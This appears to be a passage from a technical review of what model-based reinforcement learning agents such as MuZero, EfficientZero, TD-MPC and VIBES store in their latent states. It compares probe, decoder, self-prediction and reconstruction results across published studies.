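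Min-max scaling also constrained the latent state, because it always sets one entry to 0 and another to 1. This hardly matters in an Atari latent state with thousands of entries, but this agent's had only four, which left two free to vary, apart from the choice of which entries are the extremes. The true state also consists of two numbers, so the latent state could encode little else.

The experiment doesn't separate the two hypotheses. Predicting the car's motion takes both position and velocity, and so does predicting the value, since a car halfway up the hill may be about to succeed or roll back depending on its velocity. The observation contained only these two variables, so the agent had no irrelevant information to discard.

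### One run, two paths

De Vries and colleagues plotted a successful run as two paths through MuZero's latent space. For the first, they encoded every real observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the model along the same actions. The unrolled path ran through a completely different region of the space, and repeated experiments gave the same result. MuZero's loss doesn't require the two paths to match.

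The researchers then tried two extra training terms that were meant to bring the paths together. One was a self-prediction loss,

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\big\lVert h(o_{t+k})-s_t^k\big\rVert^2$$

which adds up the squared distances between the encoded and unrolled states for the same moments. Training holds the encoded states fixed and moves the unrolled ones towards them. The other term was a reconstruction loss, for which a decoder turned each unrolled state back into an observation.

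In Cart Pole, neither term helped. Plain MuZero reached a consistently perfect score in about 75% of runs, and a medium weight on either term hurt performance. In Mountain Car, both terms made MuZero learn faster, especially self-prediction, though every version reached the same final score. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the extra terms help most when rewards are rare, as they are in Mountain Car. Both terms brought the two paths closer together, and self-prediction brought them closest.

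In another test, the researchers gave the agents real observations only at fixed intervals, so the agents had to rely on unrolled states in between. Every agent still solved Mountain Car with one observation every ten steps. With one every 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode, only an agent with the self-prediction loss and a latent state of four numbers did. These results come from a single repetition.

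In the blindfold test, plain MuZero's latent states still contained enough information about position and velocity to choose good actions after ten unrolled steps, although the model had trained on only three. The unrolled states held this information in different coordinates from the encoder's, so the diverging paths do not by themselves show that the model lost it. Researchers need to fit a separate probe to unrolled states before drawing that conclusion.

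### Decoded boards and screens

A latent state for Go or Atari is far too large to plot directly. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder and looked at the pictures it produced. They used five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (in which five stones in a row win), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The full loss was

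$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The consistency term brings unrolled states closer to encoded ones, much as the self-prediction loss did in Mountain Car. The board-game agents were trained without this term, but the Atari agents were trained with it, even those without a decoder, so none of the Atari agents in the main comparison was a plain MuZero.

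| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The decoder made no consistent difference to playing strength. A lead of 89 Elo points corresponds to winning about 62% of games, but the Go rating also varied from 919 to 1,131, with no clear trend, when the researchers changed the weights on the extra terms. The differences in the table may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

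The quality of the pictures depended on the game and on how far the model had unrolled.

| Game | Decoded from encoded states | Decoded from unrolled states |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones correct | Good for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Gomoku | Some blurred stones in the wrong places | Good for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Paddle, bricks and score blur |
| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Pacman, ghosts and score blur |
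| Pong | Ball blurred | Ball and score blur |

Guei and colleagues also unrolled the models from the first move of a game to the last. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards still roughly followed the real game. In the Atari games, the decoded images did so only when the model unrolled five steps at a time, the depth used in training. They attribute this difference to the visual complexity of Atari screens.

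The decoded images were also less accurate for unfamiliar positions. When the fully trained agents encoded positions from their own early games, stones appeared in the wrong places and bricks, ghosts and balls blurred or vanished. This fits He et al.'s finding that MuZero's predictions are worse for play unlike the agent's own.

The on-screen score in Breakout is almost irrelevant to future reward, because once the remaining bricks are known, the points already won barely help predict the points to come. The score's digits blurred in the decoded images during unrolling, as value equivalence would allow. But the paddle and bricks, which do affect future points, blurred too, so the images give no sign that the model dropped irrelevant facts first.

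### Wrong pictures and right values

Guei and colleagues decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku. The decoded boards were clear for positions that could occur in a real game and blurred for impossible ones, such as a stone placed on an occupied point or a move made after the game had ended. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black.

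In one study, researchers unrolled the model to the end of 500 games and then for another 100 steps. Its values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. Training had unrolled the model only five steps at a time, so it had learned to carry the result of a game forward further than any training example required. No real board corresponds to a state past the end of a game, so a blurred image decoded from one is not an error.

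The search also averages many values, which can cancel errors of opposite sign. Guei and colleagues compared average values over 1, 15 and 30 unrolled states with the same averages over encoded states. In Go, the error was much smaller for 15 or 30 states than for one. Gomoku was similar, with errors that levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that most of the errors had the same sign.

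They then argued that search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero. The argument is sound, but its assumption fails in Pong. The Pong agent may play well anyway because an error that raises the value of every action equally doesn't change which action is best. The measurements also followed only moves the agents had played, but search spends much of its time on other moves.

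Averaging did not always keep value errors from hurting play. When Guei and colleagues increased the number of simulations, play improved in Go and Gomoku and stayed the same in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, it got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, probably because deeper trees contain more states with inaccurate values.

### A decoder that shapes what it reads

These pictures are weak evidence about an ordinary MuZero agent, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder and the agent together. The decoder's errors passed back through the dynamics function and the encoder, so training pushed information about the screen into the latent state. If a decoded board shows a stone in the right place, the latent state may encode that stone only because the agent was trained with a decoder.

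Their own experiments with the decoder's weight show how much this matters. The results below are for Breakout with the consistency loss.

| Decoder weight $\lambda_d$ | Average score | Decoded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | Mostly wrong |
| 15 | 382 | Mostly wrong |
| 25 | 359 | Much better |
| 35 | 359 | Much better |

The agents with the worst decoded pictures scored at least as well as the others. One explanation is that a low weight left the latent state free to omit parts of the screen that the agent didn't need. Another is that the low weight also slowed the decoder's learning, so the decoder failed to show information that was present. Training the networks jointly can't distinguish these explanations, because the weight affects both networks. The consistency loss also made the Breakout pictures clearer, so the main Atari results reflect two additions to MuZero. In Go, the decoded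 boards were clear at every weight, apart from a few misplaced stones at the lowest weights.

The decoder didn't draw the ball in Breakout, but the latent state must contain at least its rough position. The agent's policy and value outputs receive only the latent state, and an agent could hardly average 359 points without some information about where the ball is. A model that really omitted the ball would violate value equivalence, because the ball affects the score more than almost anything else on the screen.

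The pixel loss could explain why. Suppose the ball is a single pixel with brightness 1, and the latent state narrows its position to ten equally likely pixels. The decoder minimizes its expected squared error by setting all ten to brightness 0.1, which makes the ball almost invisible. This reduces the error only from 1, the error for leaving the ball out, to 0.9, so the decoder gains very little by learning to draw it. Errors elsewhere in a picture of 9,216 pixels easily outweigh that gain.

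A probe that predicts only the ball's coordinates can test whether a latent state encodes the ball's position, even if a decoder fails to draw the ball. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that learn to predict future screens, in Breakout and Pong. Zhang measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, but the vertical position reached only about 0.58. In Pong, both coordinates reached at least 0.95. Both models were trained to predict pixels, so these results don't show that MuZero represents the ball equally well.

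### A decoder that leaves the agent alone

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, placed a *stop-gradient* between MuZero and a decoder, so the decoder could use MuZero's latent states but its errors couldn't change them. The agents played Chaser and Climber, two games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates new levels.

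In Chaser, the decoder could recover the character's precise position from the current latent state, but not after the model unrolled five steps. A second agent, trained with a reconstruction loss, still represented the position after unrolling. Anand and colleagues found the first agent's result surprising, because the character's position matters to the task and a value-equivalent model should track it. They suggest that in varied, complex games, even the relevant dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone.

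This is the closest published test of what plain MuZero retains, and it suggests that useful information is lost during unrolling. But Anand and colleagues show only example pictures from two games and report no accuracy figures. The plain agent's decoder minimized the average pixel error, while the reconstruction loss also penalized the worst pixel so that training couldn't neglect small, difficult details. Part of the difference between the pictures may therefore come from the decoders. However, the plain agent's decoder did draw the character at the current step, so the pixel loss alone doesn't explain why the character became imprecise five steps later.

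### Probes of other value-trained agents

TD-MPC2, the successor to the continuous-control agent TD-MPC, learns from rewards, values and self-prediction. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained probes on the frozen latent states of TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWM, a world model that learns without rewards. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up a pole on a cart, and reach a target with a two-jointed arm.

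The researchers expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on randomly shuffled answers. In most cases, the error was 0 to 7% for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities. Velocities were harder to recover from agents that learned from images than from agents that received the physical state directly. The agents that learned from images had to infer speed from several frames.

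Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also measured how well unrolled latent states matched encoded ones, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match. On the cart task, TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% after ten steps when it received the physical state, but only 29.6% when it received images. Giving the image-based agent the true velocities raised its score to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward. The agent could control the pole well even though its unrolled states were far from its encoded ones, much like MuZero in Mountain Car.

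If a probe can't find the speed of the storm front in a MuZero agent, the agent may have had no use for that speed, or it may be bad at computing speeds in general. Researchers could tell these cases apart by also probing for the speed of something relevant to the task, such as a drifting rock of similar size and contrast. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider couldn't make this comparison because all the quantities they probed for were part of the physical task.

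More is known from probes of AlphaZero, which learns from the same kinds of policy and value targets as MuZero does in board games but searches with the real rules, so its network never has to predict the next position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for human chess concepts, from the presence of a passed pawn to the overall evaluation of a position. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the network's inner layers than from its input, so the network had partly computed them. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

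AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so this agreement with human concepts is evidence for natural abstractions. It is weaker evidence about how networks treat facts that don't help predict the winner. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation functions of chess programs, whose designers chose them because they help judge who is winning. Computing such concepts would help a network trained to predict the winner, whether or not other learners compute them.

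The board game Hex offers a better target. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero agent for nine patterns that Hex players use. One is the *dead cell*, a cell that can't affect the result, whichever player fills it. They tested whether the network recognized the pattern and whether the agent avoided wasting a move there. They could instead have trained a probe to predict the colour of a stone already in a dead cell. A network that had learned only from results could discard that colour, because it has no effect on the result. The colours of other stones, which are equally visible but do affect the result, would provide a comparison.

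### How much one value target teaches

In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) built a test in which the relevant facts were known exactly. Each image depended on four slowly changing numbers and a large distracting pattern. The world model resembled DreamerV3 and used a reconstruction loss, so it was not a MuZero agent. Vakalis added a value target and varied how many of the four numbers it depended on independently.

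When the model was trained on a single value target, a weighted sum of the four numbers, it stored mainly that sum. A probe recovered the sum with an $R^2$ of 0.49 but the full set of four numbers with an $R^2$ of only 0.10. If the numbers vary independently and by equal amounts, a state that contained only the sum at this accuracy would give an $R^2$ of about $0.49/4\approx0.12$ for the full set, so the model seems to have stored little else about them. When the value target depended on the distracting pattern instead, a probe recovered that pattern with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

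Vakalis then increased the number of independent value targets from one to four. The number of independent directions a probe could find in the latent state also rose from one to four, and the $R^2$ for the full set rose from 0.11 to 0.55. Giving a single target more weight did not add a direction. The theory of value equivalence predicts this pattern.

The result is also mild evidence against the claim that learners choose from a discrete set of abstractions, since this model stored a mixture of four facts without storing the facts themselves. The evidence is only mild because nothing in the artificial images made the four numbers more natural than their sums. The result does not imply that MuZero would store a single direction in a game with a single reward. Vakalis used linear targets, while a game's value function can depend on different facts in different situations, and MuZero also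 predicts rewards and policies over several steps.

### What a clean probe needs

No published experiment appears to have trained probes for reward-irrelevant facts on the frozen latent states of a plain MuZero agent. The storm game would suit such an experiment if the agent trained without a decoder or any other added loss. Researchers would freeze its networks after training and fit separate probes to encoded and unrolled states. The unrolled states need their own probes because probes of encoded states can miss errors in the dynamics. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the dynamics of a perfect model, probes of its encoded states remained perfectly accurate while its planning got worse.

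The probes also need a baseline from an untrained network with the same architecture. A randomly initialized encoder preserves much of the image, so a probe may find the storm front in an agent that has learned nothing. The comparison can also reveal active forgetting. If the probe's $R^2$ for the front falls from 0.9 before training to 0.4 afterwards, training has made the front harder to decode. Shuffling the targets, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did, doesn't show this, because it measures only how well a probe can do when the inputs and targets are unrelated.

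Zhang compared IRIS and DIAMOND with two baselines, a random model and raw pixels, for which the $R^2$ of the ball's horizontal position was −1.21 and −1.31 respectively. The ball is visible in the pixels, and always guessing the average would score 0. The baseline probes had therefore probably fitted noise in their training data, and their weakness made the trained models look better by comparison. For the paddle and the score, the raw pixels did almost as well as the trained models, so high accuracy on those two is weak evidence of what the models had learned.

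A probe's success also depends on how its target is labelled. OthelloGPT is a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello, without any reward. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount how Kenneth Li and colleagues first probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then relabelled the squares as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent, or empty, and linear probes were right more than 99% of the time, which showed that the network did represent the board. Similarly, a MuZero agent might represent the distance between the ship and the front rather than the front's position on the screen, and a probe for only one of these could miss the other.

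A probe can find information that the agent never uses. McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes measure correlation rather than causation, and Lovering and colleagues add behavioural tests for the same reason. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers can also edit the latent state and observe what changes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, with a model-free agent that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Linear probes of the agent's latent state predicted where it would later walk and push boxes far better than probes of the raw board did. Editing the representation of these plans steered the agent towards different moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that harder levels required more precise edits, and measures how often an edit changed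 the agent's action as intended.

Zhang found that larger shifts along a probe's direction changed IRIS's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But a large enough shift in any direction would probably disturb a network's predictions, so the experiment needed a control with shifts of the same size in random directions.

In the storm game, researchers could test whether the agent models the front or only retains information about it by moving the front in the encoded latent state, unrolling the model for several steps and probing the result. If the front then appeared where its speed would have taken it from the new position, the dynamics function would be predicting the weather, even if the policy and value outputs ignored it. If the front stayed where the researchers had put it, the model would only be copying it forward.

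## What self-prediction and reconstruction add to the latent state

Many agents descended from MuZero train on more than reward, value and policy, so a probe may find different things in their latent states. The two common additions are a self-prediction loss and a reconstruction loss:

$$L_{\text{self}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert s_t^k-\mathrm{sg}\big(h(o_{t+k})\big)\big\rVert^2\qquad\quad L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big\lVert d(s_t^k)-o_{t+k}\big\rVert^2$$

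Here $d$ is the decoder, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the encoding inside it as a fixed target. De Vries et al. and Guei et al. found that terms like these did not consistently improve play, but neither group tested them on image observations with scarce data.

### EfficientZero and TD-MPC

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) limited agents to 100,000 steps of each Atari game, about two hours of play. MuZero did badly with so little data. Ye and colleagues argued that rewards, values and policies provide too little information to train the dynamics function, because a reward is a single number and the value and policy targets are noisy. The encoding of the next observation provides hundreds of numbers to train on at every step.

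Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a self-prediction loss based on the angle between two vectors:

$$-\cos\Big(P_2\big(P_1(s_t^k)\big),\;\mathrm{sg}\big(P_1(h(o_{t+k}))\big)\Big)$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small extra networks, so the two latent states have to match only after $P_1$ has processed them. This term has a weight of 2 in the loss, compared with 1 for the policy and 0.25 for the value.

EfficientZero makes two other changes to MuZero. It predicts the running total of rewards instead of each reward separately, and it corrects old value targets by searching again with the current model. Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time and averaged the scores over 26 games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

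| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without corrected value targets | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| Without reward totals | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without self-prediction | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Removing self-prediction from EfficientZero hurt performance the most, lowering the score in 21 of the 26 games. In Pong, the score fell from 20.1 to −1.5. EfficientZero also randomly shifts and brightens its training images, but it did about as well without this in a separate test on eight games.

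TD-MPC, a continuous-control agent, uses a squared distance as its self-prediction loss. The targets come from a second encoder whose weights are a moving average of the main encoder's. In continuous control, an agent may not learn at all without a self-prediction loss. Voelcker and colleagues found that Farahmand's value-aware loss diverged completely on their larger tasks when they left self-prediction out.

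### Why the encoder does not collapse

An encoder can make self-prediction trivial by mapping every observation to the same vector, an outcome called *collapse*. Reward and value losses discourage collapse because a constant latent state cannot predict rewards that vary, but they do not help in a game like Montezuma's Revenge until the agent finds its first reward.

A small example shows how the stop-gradient keeps the encoding from shrinking to zero. Let $x$ be 1 when the storm front is on the left of the screen and −1 when it is on the right, and suppose the front stays on the same side with probability 0.75. The encoder stores $wx$, and the model predicts the next encoding by multiplying by $p$. The best choice is $p=0.5$, which leaves an average squared error of $0.75w^2$. Without a stop-gradient, training can reduce this error by shrinking $w$ to zero. With a stop-gradient, training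 can change $w$ only through the prediction, and the gradient is $2pw(p-0.5)$, which is zero at the best $p$, so the encoding keeps its size.

This works only if the predictor stays close to its best value. If $p$ wavers between 0.4 and 0.6, the gradient averages $0.02w$, which slowly shrinks the encoding.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result for linear encoders. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the encodings of the states. If the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder and the target has a stop-gradient, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant during training. This is because the errors of an optimal linear predictor are uncorrelated with the features it uses, so the update can rotate the features but cannot shrink or merge them. In simulations on 100 random environments, features started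 to merge when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to models that take actions as input and to agents that see only part of the state. They also trained neural networks on four simulated walking and running tasks. Without a stop-gradient, the 50-dimensional latent states lost many of their independent dimensions and the agents earned less reward. In 20 grid-world tasks with sparse rewards, only a moving-average target preserved the independent dimensions, although the theory treats it the same as a plain stop-gradient.

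### What each loss requires

Ni and colleagues sort training methods by the conditions that a perfectly trained encoder $\phi$ would satisfy. Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $z_t=\phi(h_t)$.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Value | $z_t$ determines the optimal action values |
| Reward prediction | $z_t$ and the action determine the expected reward |
| Self-prediction | $z_t$ and the action determine the probabilities of the next latent state |
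| Reconstruction | $z_t$ determines the current observation |

Reward prediction and self-prediction together make the encoder a bisimulation, so it must also satisfy the value condition. Ni and colleagues place EfficientZero and TD-MPC in this class. They list MuZero's abstraction as unknown because it satisfies the value and reward conditions but matches none of the standard kinds.

They also proved that an agent with the right action values and a self-predictive latent state needs no separate reward model. The expected reward is the difference between the value of acting now and the discounted value of what follows:

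$$r(z,a)=Q(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\big]$$

A latent state that contains only the ship and the rocks can satisfy the value, reward and self-prediction conditions, because the storm affects neither the score nor the ship. A latent state that contains the whole screen and its history can also satisfy them, so self-prediction lets the encoder drop the storm but does not require it to.

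Self-prediction does change what happens if part of the storm gets into the latent state. Suppose the front moves one column per frame, leftward in half of all games and rightward in the rest. A plain MuZero encoder might encode the front's position by accident, but no term in the loss would train the model to predict where the front goes next. Under self-prediction, the front's next position is part of the target. A latent state without the direction of travel predicts that position wrongly in every frame, so training pushes the encoder to compute the direction, and the model can learn to predict the storm's movement. EfficientZero could avoid this, since $P_1$ could filter the storm from both sides of the comparison.

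Reconstruction requires the encoder to keep information about the storm. Reconstructing the current screen requires only the storm front's position, but reconstructing later screens from unrolled states also requires its speed.

Ye and colleagues tested what their agents kept by freezing the trained networks and then fitting a decoder. The decoder reproduced the current observation well, even for the agent trained without self-prediction. This is direct evidence that an encoder can keep most of an image even when no loss requires it to, though it comes from example pictures and a short training run. The decoder recovered the basic picture from unrolled states only for the agent trained with self-prediction. Ye and colleagues attribute that difference partly to a shift between encoded and unrolled states, like the one in Mountain Car, so the difference doesn't show that the agent without self-prediction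 had lost the information.

### A preference for what lasts

Tang and colleagues also worked out which features self-prediction favours when the latent state has a limited number of dimensions. When the transition matrix is symmetric, self-predictive training moves towards the eigenvectors of that matrix with the largest $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a feature whose expected next value is $\lambda$ times its present value.

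In the reduced storm game, the front switches sides on every move, so its side has $\lambda=-1$. Suppose the ship is near the rocks half the time and clear of them otherwise, with an 80% chance of staying in the same state on each move. Whether the ship is near the rocks then has $\lambda=0.6$. A raindrop that appears at random in each frame has $\lambda=0$. The squares are 1, 0.36 and 0, so an encoder with room for only one of these features would do best to keep the front's side, even though only the rocks affect the score.

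This loss comes closest, of those considered so far, to building in the natural abstraction hypothesis. Features with $\lambda$ near 1 or −1 carry information that persists for a long time, like the second bit of the message in Wentworth's telephone example. But the analysis assumes a linear encoder, a fixed policy and no rewards, and training can get stuck before it reaches the best features. In a full agent, the reward and value losses also push the latent state towards representing the rocks.

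Self-prediction can help even without planning. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, added it to SimbaV2, a leading model-free agent, and improved the agent's results on 11 control tasks. But *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that the same kind of loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

### New levels and new tasks

Anand and colleagues compared the additions on MuZero itself. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on unseen levels. One version used a *contrastive loss*, which trains the model to pick out the encoding of the true future observation from among other encodings.

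| Agent | Normalized score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, also trained to predict values with a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

All three additions helped, though reconstruction helped least. They made almost no difference with only 10 training levels, and the large gains appeared with 100 or more. Agents with an added loss also did better on new levels than plain MuZero agents with equal training scores. Apparently, a model trained on value alone can fit its training levels with features that don't work on new ones.

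The gains mostly disappeared when the reward changed. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm, then tested them on new ones. Without further training, plain MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time after the 10 tasks and 17.7% after the 45, compared with 25.0% and 18.5% with reconstruction. After fine-tuning on the new tasks, the agent with reconstruction finished slightly ahead, but it lost at least as much reward during fine-tuning as plain MuZero did.

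This result casts some doubt on the idea that a fuller model prepares an agent for new goals. Anand and colleagues suggest that the agents may have struggled mainly to discover what the new tasks rewarded, and a better model of the arm would not help with that. The test also provides little evidence about whether it helps to model details that were irrelevant in training, because the arm and the objects around it mattered there too. A new task that depended on such a detail, like the storm, would be a fairer test of reconstruction.

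### Distracting backgrounds

Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations in simulated walking and running tasks. As the noise grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than self-predicting agents. Agents trained on value alone did worse than both, which surprised the researchers, since those agents didn't have to predict the noise. Not having to predict noise evidently helps little when the training signal is too weak for an agent to learn what matters. In the grid-world tasks, which had clean observations and rare rewards, predicting observations worked best.

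Self-prediction gives an agent no incentive to encode fresh noise, which is unpredictable, but a predictable distraction is a harder test. When Li added bouncing coloured balls behind a simulated body, the self-predicting agent barely improved on any of the three tasks, while Dreamer still made some progress. Li suggests that the agent could reduce its loss by encoding the balls' motion. The preference for lasting features would lead to the same result, although Li did not probe the latent states to check whether they encoded the motion.

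Self-prediction can succeed despite visual distractions. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a self-predictive agent against other methods. The agent came first on all five tasks with driving videos in the background, and on three with randomly placed circles.

The most informative comparison changes the loss but keeps the network the same. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called VIBES to predict rewards and its own next latent state. A second network, the adversary, predicts the same latent state from the full history. If the adversary predicts it better than the model does, the latent state must have discarded useful information, and the loss rises. The tasks had background videos, changing body colours and a moving camera, and the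 test videos were new to the agents.

| Agent | Mean over six tasks | Reaching a target | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| Same network with reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |

Reconstruction hurt performance a great deal on average but not in the walking task, and Freed and colleagues could not explain why. It also did little harm when the background was static. In two robot-arm tasks set in photographed rooms, DreamerV3 did about as well as VIBES but used roughly three times as many parameters.

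Freed and colleagues used those rooms to measure how much information about the background each agent kept. For each latent state, they found the five most similar ones from other episodes and counted how many came from the same room. With 88 rooms, chance would give about 1.1%. In the cube-lifting task, the figure was 40.9% for DreamerV3 and 8.0% for VIBES, so even VIBES, which was built to discard the background, kept some information about it.

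The VIBES theory explains why a trace of a distraction can survive in the latent state. A latent state that preserves the entire history also minimizes the VIBES loss, so the loss alone does not remove distractions. The pressure to remove them comes from fixing the length of each latent vector and adding a little noise to it, which limits how much information the vector can carry. MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC do not have this noisy channel.

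In the reaching task, VIBES also gave similar latent states to situations that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target around the centre. The absolute angle of the arm is visible in every frame, and a person describing the scene would probably mention it, but the best movements don't depend on it. This is only mild evidence against the strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because similar latent states may still differ enough for a probe to recover the angle.

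### Fidelity and useful features

Reconstruction often preserves more of the physical state than self-prediction does. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical encoders on videos of a walking figure, without reward. One reconstructed the video and the other predicted the encodings of hidden patches. Linear probes recovered the body's positions and velocities with an $R^2$ of 0.78 from the reconstructing encoder and 0.47 from the predictive one. But over 47-step unrolls, errors grew to an average of 8.0 times the single-step level with reconstruction and 6.5 times with prediction.

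*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) found a different pattern in agents that also learned from reward. Self-prediction generally made the current physical state easier to recover, and predicting observations did the same for the next state. Learning from reward may explain part of the disagreement. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) analysed linear models with distractions and found that self-prediction works well when added to value learning, while reconstruction can give more useful features when it is the only loss.

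A latent state that predicts its own future well can still give poor values. In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) unrolled a self-predictive model and found that the values it assigned to imagined states were consistently off in several environments. They added a loss that moves the action values of each imagined state towards those of the corresponding real state, a direct form of value equivalence. They kept the self-prediction loss as well, because early value estimates are too inaccurate to train a model on their own.

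### Where current agents stand

| Agent | What trains the latent state | Does the loss allow it to omit the storm? |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Yes |
| EfficientZero | Reward, value, policy, self-prediction | Yes, but any part it keeps may have to be predictable |
| TD-MPC, TD-MPC2 | Reward, value, self-prediction | Yes, but any part it keeps has to be predictable |
| VIBES | Reward, self-prediction with an adversary | Yes, and a narrow channel encourages it |
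| MuZero with reconstruction | Reward, value, policy, observations | No |
| DreamerV3 | Reward, observations, its own next latent state | No |

Plain MuZero comes closest to pure value equivalence, though its policy targets can preserve arbitrary preferences. EfficientZero and the TD-MPC agents are less purely value-equivalent because their latent states must also support predictions that no value depends on. Dreamer is much less so. Freed and colleagues say that DreamerV4, which learns from unlabelled video before it has a task, makes the opposite trade-off to theirs, using a larger model to get features that don't depend on one reward.

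These differences affect how to interpret probe results. If a probe recovered the storm front's speed from EfficientZero's latent state, the self-prediction loss could explain why it was there. The same result in plain MuZero, which lacks that loss, would be much stronger evidence for natural abstractions.
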